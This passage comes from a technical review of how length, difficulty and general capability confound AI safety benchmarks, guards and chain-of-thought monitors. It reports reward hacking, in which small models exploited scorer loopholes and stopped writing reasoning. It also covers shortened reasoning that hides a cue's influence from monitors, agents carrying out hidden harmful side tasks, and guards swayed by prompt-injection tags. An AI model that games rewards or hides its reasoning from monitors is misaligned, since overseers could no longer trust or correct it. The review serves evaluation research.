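where each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation. With the values above, the numerator is 0.56 − 0.56, so the partial correlation is zero. If the two scores instead had a correlation of 0.70, it would be 0.14/0.43, or 0.33.

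Controlling for capability works only as well as capability is measured. Suppose capability is the only link between the two safety scores, but the researcher's measure correlates 0.9 with true capability. The measure's correlations with the two scores are then 0.72 and 0.63, and the partial correlation between the scores is 0.20 instead of zero. Part of the effect of capability remains and looks like a specific link between the safety scores.

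Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) brought this problem to wide attention in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to the practice of presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This component explained 70.8% of the variance, and each model's value on it served as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between these capability scores and the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

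MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests of how well models satisfy human preferences, had correlations of 0.787 and 0.621 with the capability component. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. They noted that capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, but the more relevant figure is the benchmarks' correlation with the component, which is typically about 0.84 because the component explains 70.8% of their variance. By this standard, MT-Bench is almost as closely correlated with the component as a typical capability benchmark, and Chatbot Arena is less so. A high correlation across models does not prove that capability causes the safety score, since developers with more resources may invest more in both.

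### Evidence since *Safetywashing*

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, has since found that the relationship between safety and capability scores varies widely across kinds of safety. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of their own kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Benchmarks for refusal of harmful requests and for over-refusal were exceptions. They mainly reflected a trade-off between the two, since models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

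A model's general capability can affect its score on a safety benchmark. In an example from BBQ, a common test of social bias, a model reads that a man and a woman go to the gym and must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy had a correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks.

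The scoring method can also make benchmark scores correlate. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted their correlation better than whether they measured the same concept. The effect of sharing a concept was positive when they distinguished three scoring formats but disappeared when they distinguished only judged from unjudged benchmarks, so the analysis does not cleanly separate the influence of the concept from that of the scoring method. Still, agreement between two judged benchmarks could partly reflect the judge.

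Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general capability, but suggest that future work could residualise each benchmark on the first principal component of all the benchmarks. This component could reflect safety as well as capability, because it would be computed partly from the safety scores. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by computing their component from capability benchmarks alone.

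Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that no single number describes safety well. In a factor analysis of 134 models, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models on the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). A single adjustment for "general safety" would therefore hide important differences, and an average score would depend on how many benchmarks of each kind it included.

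Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated partial correlations for agent-safety benchmarks. They measured capability as the average score on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning. They converted all scores to ranks, used regression to remove the part of each safety score and each outcome that capability predicted, and correlated what was left. The benchmarks in the table are AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes; InjecAgent, which tests resistance to prompt injection; and R-Judge, which tests how well a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Higher scores are better or safer throughout.

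| Measure | Success on ordinary tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (ordinary correlation) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted for capability | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted for capability | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted for capability | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |

More capable models tend to do better on ordinary tasks, but they are not consistently safer. The strongest adjusted association, 0.72, is between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which suggests that their results share a factor other than knowledge. AgentHarm had little relation to blackmail and leaks, so the association is not evidence of a general tendency to be safe.

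These results come from only 19 to 21 models, and the correlations can change with the choice of models. Wang, Han and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge specificity among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but among 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude. The correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks also weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the set to 40 models, although the change was within the margin of error. Failing to find a link after adjustment is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

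AgentHarm counts a harmful attempt that fails as safe, so a model can get a good safety score because it lacks the capability to complete the task. Adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores removes only part of this effect, because neither benchmark tests the ability to use tools or carry out a plan.

R-Judge tests models as monitors. Among 20 models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and safe records labelled correctly. They correlated at only 0.16 with specificity, the share of safe records labelled correctly. More capable models therefore tended to be better monitors overall, but not much better at avoiding false alarms. A developer choosing a monitor has no reason to adjust balanced accuracy for capability, because a monitor that catches more unsafe behaviour is useful whatever makes it better. A researcher testing a new training method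 does need the adjustment, to tell whether the method improved monitoring or just produced a more capable model.

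## Tests that reveal a length or difficulty confound

When length predicts harm in a test set, a classifier can use length, but it might not. Demirkiran and Ernstberger use a three-level audit to tell whether it does. The auditor first checks whether a simple cue such as length predicts the labels, then whether the classifier's decisions are associated with the cue, and finally whether changing only the cue changes the decisions. Each level takes more work than the one before. A positive result at one level is a reason to move to the next, but it can't replace the next test.

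The easiest test is to plot the classifier's score against length, with harmful and harmless examples in different colours. If the colours cover different ranges of length, length predicts the label. If the points of one colour slope up or down, the score varies with length among examples that share a label.

Plotting the label rate against length can also reveal a pattern that AUROC misses. In Wang and Li's chest X-ray data, the hallucination rate was 59.1% in the shortest fifth of answers, 34.6% in the next fifth and 97.3% in the longest. The AUROC of raw length captures only a steady rise or fall, so it understates how well length predicts these labels.

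### Does length predict the labels?

A length-only baseline is a rule *r* that receives the length *z* of each example and nothing else. Its score is

S_pred(*r*) = M({(*r*(*z*_i), *y*_i)})

where *y*_i is the label of example *i* and M is a measure such as AUROC.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested how well command length alone separates attacks from honest runs in LinuxArena, a collection of records of AI agents working on live software systems, some of which carry out a harmful side task. The public sample repeats the same actions under different monitor runs, so they removed duplicates, which left 176 attacks and 400 honest runs with shell commands. The attackers' commands were shorter on average, and mean command length alone, with shorter commands scored as more suspicious, had an AUROC of 0.910 (95% interval 0.873 to 0.941). A classifier trained on the text of the commands reached only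 0.934.

An auditor can easily make the length baseline too weak. One way is to choose the wrong measure of length. In a smaller group of LinuxArena runs, all scored by the same monitor, mean command length had an AUROC of 0.905, while the number of actions had an AUROC of 0.947. Honest runs in that group averaged about 62 actions and attacks about 12. Another way is to pool models that behave differently. Wang and Li found an AUROC of 0.782 for length over all their models, but 0.908 for InternVL2 alone.

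A length baseline near 0.5 can also occur because a token limit made nearly all the responses the same length. Token count performed at chance on Agnimo and colleagues' long factual articles, but 99.45% of Llama-2-13B's valid responses there had reached the 256-token limit. The result is therefore weak evidence of how token count would perform without the limit.

Mishra and colleagues recommend also reporting the baseline at a threshold. They set a length threshold that catches 90% of the attacks and measure the share of negatives that exceed it. A low share indicates a confound because length separates the classes, and on CoSafe the share was zero.

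A length-only baseline can also check whether a remedy worked. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) compares hallucinated and correct answers only within the same ranges of length. After this matching, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset, so the remedy had worked.

For difficulty, the equivalent baseline uses information about the question but not the answer being tested. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) applies such a baseline to probes that predict early in a model's reasoning whether its final answer will be correct. The data were 192,315 public answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each answer's score was the share of the *other* answers to the same problem that were correct. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only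 one other answer. Reported AUROCs for published probes range from 0.79 to 0.95, so most of their performance could come from recognising hard problems.

A high score from a length-only baseline does not show that the classifier relies on length, because the predictions of a classifier that recognises harm would also correlate with length on such a test set.

### Is length associated with the scores?

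For the same reason, the correlation between score and length over a whole test set is hard to interpret. If score and length are related only through the label, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with the label. This product is positive whenever harmful examples are longer on average and the classifier does better than chance. The correlation within each class, where the label is constant, avoids this problem.

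*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tests for a length confound by correlating a hallucination detector's confidence score with answer length. The detector takes the 100 most probable candidates for the answer's first token and calculates the entropy *H* of their probabilities. Confidence is 1 − *H*/log 100, which is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when the candidates are equally likely. Across three models and two sets of factual questions, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to −0.25.

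Wrong answers tended to be longer and less confident, so Gabriel and Wang removed the linear effect of correctness from both length and confidence. Because correctness has only two values, this amounts to subtracting each class's mean. The correlations between length and confidence shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 on PopQA, but remained at −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral on TriviaQA.

A correlation of −0.18 between length and confidence explains only 3% of the variation in confidence within a class, but it can still matter. If wrong answers on TriviaQA are one standard deviation longer than right ones and the scores are normally distributed, length contributes 0.18 standard deviations to the gap in confidence between the classes. Without that contribution, Llama's AUROC of 0.794 would be about 0.76. Calculating the correlation separately for each class also helps, because a positive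 slope in one and a negative slope in the other can cancel.

A test for a length confound sometimes needs to cover only one class of response. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a request is harmful instead of giving a stock refusal. Their LLM judge might have rated the new responses as safer just because they were longer. But among 998 refusals from three training methods, longer ones were rated slightly *more* harmful (r = 0.208). Restricting the check to refusals was sensible, since a harmful answer can also be long. However, 96.3% of the refusals had the safest possible score, so the correlation depends on only the other 37 or so.

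The correlation between length and score can also change when responses are grouped by topic or type of prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, in 1,200 responses from Google's Gemini models. Length had a correlation of 0.178 with the judges' sycophancy scores overall, but the correlation was as high as 0.548 within a single category of prompt, and it was −0.163 in a category where users sought praise. The paper treats the negative correlation as evidence against a pure length effect, because a judge that responded only to length would produce a positive correlation in every category. A judge with a milder preference for length could still produce a negative correlation if the most flattering responses in that category were short.

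A cue that is either present or absent needs no correlation. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compare the guard's average decision with and without it:

Δ_assoc(C) = E[*g*(*x*) | *a*(*z*) = 1, *x* in C] − E[*g*(*x*) | *a*(*z*) = 0, *x* in C]

*g*(*x*) is 1 if the guard blocks example *x*, and *a*(*z*) is 1 if the cue is present. C is a group of comparable examples, such as those with the same label. For length, *a*(*z*) could be 1 for texts longer than the median.

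#### A strong cue that the monitor did not simply copy

LinuxArena shows why the second level is necessary. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 rated how suspicious each action in the smaller group was. Demirkiran and Ernstberger scored each run by its highest action rating and calculated AUROC within quartiles of length. The weighted average was 0.896 for the monitor and 0.607 for length. A monitor that only reproduced the length ranking would also have fallen to 0.607.

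The quartiles do not hold the number of actions fixed, but this probably worked against the monitor, because the highest rating tends to be higher in runs with more actions, and the honest runs had about five times as many as the attacks. A more serious limitation is that people wrote the attacks and Claude Opus produced the honest runs, so the monitor could have separated them by authorship. At a 1% false positive rate over whole runs, the monitor caught only 42.9% of attacks, compared with 22.9% for command length.

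Another approach is to measure a model's accuracy on the examples where the simple rule gives the wrong answer. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) audits tests in which a model must judge whether a request is safe given an image. In one of them, the safe images came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web, so image size predicted the label. If the models relied on image size, their accuracy should have dropped on the 212 cases where the size rule fails. None of the commercial models showed a clear drop in either class, though a sample this small could miss a modest drop.

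Some researchers correlate a classifier's errors with length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that its detector's errors have a correlation of at most 0.091 with any of several features of the output, while an LLM judge's errors have a correlation of 0.173 with length. This test can miss a classifier that relies entirely on length. In the 200-text example from the first section, the length rule wrongly flags 20 long harmless texts and misses 20 short harmful ones. The correlation is zero because the rule makes the same number of errors at each length. Plotting false positives and misses separately against length would reveal the pattern.

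#### Why removing a length feature proves little

If a classifier's score does not fall when length is removed from its inputs, either the classifier never used length or its other inputs carry the same information. The second was true of Ozmen and Majumdar's attack predictor, in which path length supplied the same information as the turn count.

A better version of the test is to try predicting length from the remaining inputs. If this works, the classifier still has access to length. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equalising the lengths themselves, and using the difference as a measure of the confound.

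An auditor can also start with the baseline and add the classifier's information to it. Bulut tested difficulty this way, using a baseline of each problem's official difficulty level, topic and surface statistics, plus the identity of the model. The baseline's AUROC on held-out problems was 0.83. Adding 15 features of the model's internal state over its first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167. The experiment therefore detected no information beyond difficulty, but it could not rule out a moderate amount.

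### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The most direct test for a difficulty confound compares the scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) describes two questions with ten responses each, where a confidence score has an AUROC of 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. As with the long and short texts in the first section, this can happen if nine responses to one question are right but only one to the other, and the score is higher for every response to the first question but doesn't distinguish right from wrong responses within either question.

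Bulut expresses the general relationship as

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. In the two-question example λ is 0.18. If a test has one answer per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no comparison between attempts. No refinement of the statistics can recover one, so the researcher has to collect more answers or rely on a question-only baseline.

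Bulut then rebuilt a published probe using 128 problems with 256 answers each. The probe used the model's internal state after four tokens, and its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers, its average AUROC within a problem was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), about chance, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from distinguishing between problems.

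Other signals remain predictive when difficulty is held constant. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares attempts at questions of equal difficulty, measured by how many of three other models solved each one. A model's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74, and the paper's own method had 0.79. These figures may be slightly too high, because there are only four possible difficulty scores and questions with the same score still differ somewhat in difficulty.

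Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not for length or timing. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. On the larger set of 237 pairs, it did so 76% of the time when the wrong answer committed to a final choice first, but only 52% of the time otherwise, so it may have detected early commitment rather than error. Length was still a confound in Bulut's data. A follow-up analysis found a strong signal within three of the 22 problems, and in two of those the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones.

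### Holding out whole sources

If harmful and harmless examples come from different collections, a random split puts texts from every collection in both the training and test sets. Holding out one collection at a time prevents the classifier from learning the style of the collection it is tested on.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with 18 datasets of ordinary prompts, jailbreaks, prompt injections and other attacks. Its AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with each dataset held out in turn. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so any feature that identified one of these also predicted its label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

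The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from many separately trained probes. Their scales may differ, which could lower the AUROC even if each probe ranked its own dataset well. Scale differences cannot fully explain the lower AUROC, because accuracy on individual datasets also fell by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points compared with their standard test sets.

Sources differ in topic, format and phrasing as well as length, so holding one out does not isolate the effect of length. A source holdout can also miss a length confound completely if harmful texts are shorter in every source, because a classifier can learn this from the training sources and apply it to the held-out one. The text classifier on LinuxArena had an AUROC of 0.934 with each software environment held out in turn, and at least 0.900 in each of the ten, so whatever distinguished attacks from honest runs was common to all the environments.

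Some other shortcuts fail as soon as the domain changes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also built a lookup table for steps from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents. The table recorded whether each tool was usually safe or unsafe. Its F1 was 0.901 when training and test steps came from the same domains but 0.495 when they held out a whole domain, because only 17.3% of the steps used a tool that appeared in another domain. To find out whether a length shortcut transfers, an auditor also has to run the length-only baseline on each held-out source.

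### Does changing the cue change the decision?

At the third level, the auditor edits the cue and keeps everything relevant to safety the same. For a guard that always gives the same answer to the same input, the result is the share of decisions that change under the edit T:

p_flip(T) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*(*x*_i) ≠ *g*(T(*x*_i))]

Many language models give varying answers, and then a changed decision may be chance. A guard that blocks a step 90% of the time will disagree with itself on two identical calls 18% of the time. For such guards, Demirkiran and Ernstberger estimate the average change in the probability of blocking from repeated calls:

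Δ_T = (1/*n*) Σ {Pr[*g*(T(*x*_i)) = 1] − Pr[*g*(*x*_i) = 1]}

One test used a cue from AgentDojo, a pair of tags labelled "INFORMATION" that surrounds injected text. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.45% of the safe steps that had the tags in their history and 0.37% of those that didn't. This was the largest gap among seven guards, but the two groups of steps also differed in their requests and histories.

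The experiment used 64 steps with the tags, half of them safe. One edit replaced the tags with ones labelled "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT", and another gave the tools meaningless names. A placebo edit changed only the whitespace around the data, to show how much any formatting change affects the guard. The experiment called Haiku three times on each version, in mixed order, so that drift in the service over time would not look like an effect of the edits. It was then repeated with GPT-5.6 Luna.

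| Edit | Change in blocking, Haiku 4.5 (points) | Change in blocking, GPT-5.6 Luna (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New tags | −8.33 | 0.00 |
| Meaningless tool names | +11.46 | +1.04 |
| Whitespace only (placebo) | −1.56 | +1.04 |

After subtracting the placebo, Haiku's changes were −6.77 points (range −12.82 to −1.61) and +13.02 points (4.92 to 21.72). Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false positives changed. Its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.8% with the new tags and fell to 62.0% with the meaningless names. Wording differences that a benchmark's designer might consider trivial can therefore noticeably change a guard's result.

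The effects did not reproduce in other models. Luna had a gap of 10.48 points between safe steps with and without the tags, but editing the tags had no measurable effect on it. A compressed copy of TS-Guard, a guard model built for this task, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps with new tags. An association at the second level therefore does not reliably predict the size of the effect at the third, and an effect in one guard is weak evidence about another.

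Even Haiku's sensitivity doesn't prove that it relies on a bad shortcut, because the new tags state more clearly that the text is untrusted, and a tool's name may legitimately help a guard judge an action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have people check that the edited versions were equivalent.

Tests of LLM judges also need repeated calls on identical input, to measure how often a judge changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewords judges' instructions without changing their meaning and compares the results with that baseline. Without the baseline, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of four judges. Compared with it, rewording multiplied the odds of a changed verdict by 2.38 for GPT-5.4-mini and by 16.26 for Gemini-Flash.

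#### Edits that change length

Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not edit length, so their experiment cannot show whether the LinuxArena monitor uses it. Padding could test this, but it has to be neutral. *Style Over Substance* (2026) adds wrappers to fixed replies and reports wrappers that change the tone without adding a claim separately from those that add one, such as "I can't help with that". Both kinds also lengthen the reply, so separating the effect of tone from that of length would require a third, neutral wrapper of the same length.

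*Rift* (2026) used padding to test a deception detector based on the rank of a model's activations, roughly the number of independent directions they span. Rank rises with length, and the prompts that told the model to lie were longer than the honest ones. *Rift* added repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. AUROC on 20 geographical facts stayed at 1.000, and the paper concludes that the difference in rank reflects deception rather than length.

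That conclusion is too strong. The average score for lies fell from 1.49 to 1.33 times the score for honest prompts, so length accounted for part of the gap. The AUROC could not show this because it was already at its maximum. Repeated tokens also probably add less to the rank than ordinary instructions of the same length. Padding the honest prompts with role-play instructions that do not ask for a lie would be a fairer control.

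A ceiling effect also limits the padding test by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues. They gave their judge a short refusal and a padded one for each harmful prompt, and both received the safest score. Padding cannot improve a score that is already the best possible, so the test could not have detected a judge that rates longer responses as safer. If the unpadded responses scored in the middle of the scale, padding could move the judge's rating in either direction.

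## When length is evidence and should be kept

When an audit shows that a classifier responds to length, removing that response is right if the link between length and harm comes from how researchers built the test, but wrong if harm itself changes how much a model or a person writes. AUROC cannot distinguish the two cases, so the evaluator has to know what causes the link. In the 200-text example from the first section, the length rule would score the same whether an arbitrary stopping rule had made the harmful texts long or harmful content took more words.

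### Three causal patterns

Length can reflect how the data were collected, as in Ozmen and Majumdar's multi-turn attacks, where the experimenters' turn limit determined how long a failed attack lasted. Real attackers can stop or continue whenever they like, so the evaluator should remove the resulting difference in length, ideally by collecting new data under a stopping rule that doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeds.

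Length can also result from the behaviour the classifier is meant to detect. One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In one programming setting, the scorer accepted any program that contained the word "else". The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to exploit this and stopped writing any reasoning, so a chain-of-thought monitor would have had nothing to read. The cheating caused the missing reasoning, so comparing only responses of equal length would have discarded the clearest sign of cheating.

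Raw length did not reveal the cheating in every setting. In a mathematics task, the prompt leaked the correct answer disguised as a problem number. Reasoning length changed similarly during training whether or not the model was learning to cheat, because the cheating model still wrote out a plausible solution before giving the leaked answer.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues measured how much of its reasoning a model needed to earn its reward. They cut each chain of thought at several percentages of its length, made the model answer immediately, and plotted the average reward against the percentage kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score. It is about 0.9 if the first 10% of the reasoning is enough to earn the full reward, and about 0.1 if the model needs 90%. They count a response as cheating if its score is above the average for the same model before training.

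In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0 in mathematics and 0.6 in programming. A language model reading the full reasoning reached about 0.7 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in programming. Cheating therefore reduced the reasoning the model needed, even when it did not reduce the reasoning the model wrote. TRACE is still sensitive to difficulty, because a model can also answer an easy problem early without cheating.

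In the third pattern, length is a common effect of two separate causes. Suppose hard problems make an agent's reasoning longer and cheating makes it shorter. The agent cheats on half of the easy problems and half of the hard ones, and the four kinds of run in the table are equally common. A monitor gives hard problems higher scores, perhaps because of their vocabulary, but cannot detect cheating.

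| Problem | Agent | Length of reasoning | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | honest | medium | low |
| Easy | cheating | short | low |
| Hard | honest | long | high |
| Hard | cheating | medium | high |

Over all runs, the monitor's AUROC for cheating is 0.5, which is correct because the monitor can't detect cheating. But among the runs of medium length, every cheating run is on a hard problem and every honest run is on an easy one, so matching on length raises the AUROC to 1.0. The short and long runs cannot correct this, because each group contains only one class. With real data, the lengths would overlap and the effect would be smaller.

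Comparing runs of equal *difficulty* gives the correct AUROC of 0.5. It also shows how useful length is here, because a rule that treats shorter reasoning as more suspicious has an AUROC of 1.0 among runs of equal difficulty, compared with 0.875 over all runs.

Selecting on any other common effect can cause the same problem. Reward is one such effect, because both cheating and skill lead to it, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared cheating responses only with honest ones that had also earned the reward. They defined a cheating response as one that would have failed without the loophole, so the cheating responses probably came from harder problems than the honest successes. Their mathematics monitor mostly reacted to logical errors, which are also more common on hard problems, so some of its apparent ability to detect cheating may have come from difficulty. The same selection probably made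 the test harder for TRACE, because honest answers to easy problems tend to have high TRACE scores.

### Longer reasoning and easier monitoring

Length can matter to a chain-of-thought monitor even when it does not predict misbehaviour, because a longer chain of thought may contain more evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three groups:

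- Intervention tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that it changed the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

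The metric is called g-mean². Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give its formula for intervention tests. Call the added text the cue and the answer it points to the cued answer. Then

g-mean² = TPR_adj × √(TNR_no cue × TNR_cue)

The two true-negative rates (TNR) are the shares of responses the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when there is no cue and when there is a cue but the model gives another answer. The adjusted true-positive rate (TPR_adj) allows for the fact that some cued answers would have occurred anyway. If a model gives the cued answer 80% of the time with the cue and 30% without it, the cue accounts for at least 50 of every 80 cued answers, or 62.5%. A monitor that flags half of the cued answers gets a TPR_adj of 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. With true-negative rates of 0.95 and 0.90, its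 g-mean² is 0.74. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The adjustment can overstate performance, because a monitor that flags 62.5% of the cued answers gets a TPR_adj of 1 even if some of those answers would have occurred without the cue.

OpenAI found that monitorability improved as models reasoned for longer. It also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared them at equal average pass rates on science, mathematics and programming tests. A small model reasoning at length could match a large model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend.

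Difficulty could explain part of the relation between length and monitorability. When a researcher compares one model's long and short responses, the long ones tend to answer harder problems, which may require the model to write down more of what influenced it. Changing the reasoning effort on a fixed set of tasks is better evidence because it holds difficulty constant.

But the questions that count towards g-mean² can still change, because the metric uses only those on which the cue makes the cued answer more likely. A model that reasons longer may solve more easy questions without relying on the cue, which would leave harder ones in the calculation. Matching models by average pass rate does not prevent this. Scoring every level of effort on the same questions would help, provided the cue affects the answers at each level.

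### Training models to reason briefly

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to change the length of their reasoning, using three methods that developers use to reduce cost. ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises deviations from it. A group length penalty (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem and rewards correct ones for being shorter than the others. All the training problems came from mathematics competitions.

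The models then received two kinds of cue. The first revealed a user's opinion, to test for sycophancy. The second added a misleading sentence to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. A separate language model read only the chain of thought and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer.

Sycophancy remained easy to detect. No trained model's g-mean² fell more than 0.08 below its original's, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. A model can reveal in one sentence that it is adapting to a user's politics, and even the shortest chains usually began by summarising the user's profile.

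On the medical questions, g-mean² fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The same L1-trained model lost little with a target of 3,000 tokens and more with 1,000. Since only the target in the prompt differed between these runs, the shorter target itself probably caused much of the loss.

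Some of the shortened chains no longer mentioned the cue. With the 512-token target, the monitor classified Qwen3-8B as ignoring the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, compared with 6% for the original model. Other chains mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with the model's own medical argument, and the share of these rose from 11% to 37% for Qwen3-4B. A search for the cue's wording would still find it in these chains, but they would give the monitor no evidence that the cue had decided the answer.

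Whether a chain can be monitored depends on more than its token count. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, yet scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. Across all settings, the loss of monitorability was more closely related to how far training had shortened a model's reasoning from its original length (rank correlation 0.68). A monitor that works on one model's 500-token chains may therefore fail on another's.

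A separate test measured faithfulness by checking whether a chain of thought helped other models predict the original model's answers to related questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. The change in faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in length, so missing text does not explain every loss. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 65% and slightly improved faithfulness.

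Earlier results, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise them, were also mixed. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect of a word-count penalty on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. None of these results establish what happens in long agent tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a test in which agents pursue hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete its tasks reliably enough.

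The medical results are a reason not to try to correct a length confound by cutting all chains of thought to the same length, because the cut may delete the sentence that reveals the misbehaviour.

### A detector that never learns which class is longer

Length may also be fair evidence for a detector that has had no chance to learn the test's quirks. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) makes this argument for a detector of hidden instructions. One copy of a model was told that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and so should act helpfully, while another copy received no such instruction. Both answered everyday moral dilemmas in two or three sentences, and Amram removed any answer that looked suspicious.

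The detector is a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant. It calculates how probable an answer is after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description:

Λ = log P(answer | harmful description) − log P(answer | neutral description)

A higher Λ counts as evidence of the hidden instruction. Amram got an AUROC of 0.62 from a single answer and 0.94 from the sum of Λ over 30 answers. GPT-4.1, which saw both candidate instructions and had to choose between them, scored 0.48.

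Λ is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with the length of the answer. Amram kept the raw sum because the detector has no information about which copy writes longer answers and was not fitted to labelled examples. He argues that if Λ nevertheless rises with length in the right direction, that is a legitimate signal. The argument is weaker for a classifier trained on labelled answers, because it could have learned which class was longer in the training data.

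Amram also repeated eight comparisons after using regression to remove the part of Λ that length predicts. In seven of them, the AUROC for single answers changed by at most 0.01. For the secretly harmful copy, for example, it fell from 0.62 to 0.61, and the AUROC over 30 answers fell from 0.94 to 0.93. In the eighth, between a model instructed to love owls and one with no instruction, the AUROC for a single answer fell from 0.88 to 0.81. In a comparison of number sequences from owl-loving and eagle-loving models, the adjustment raised the AUROC over 30 sequences from 0.84 to 0.89.

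The result for the harmful instruction is good evidence that the detector was using something other than length. But answers to the dilemmas were supposed to be two or three sentences long, so their length could vary little, and the test cannot show how much the detector would rely on length in ordinary conversations.

Even without labels, length can also help by chance. Suppose the neutral description makes every token slightly more probable, whichever copy wrote the answer. Longer answers then get a lower Λ, so the copy that happens to write shorter answers looks more harmful. Summing over many answers magnifies this effect. If length alone gives an AUROC of 0.55 for one answer, and the scores are independent and normally distributed, the sum over 30 answers has an AUROC of about 0.75. Amram notes the same danger for any chance match between a description and a class.

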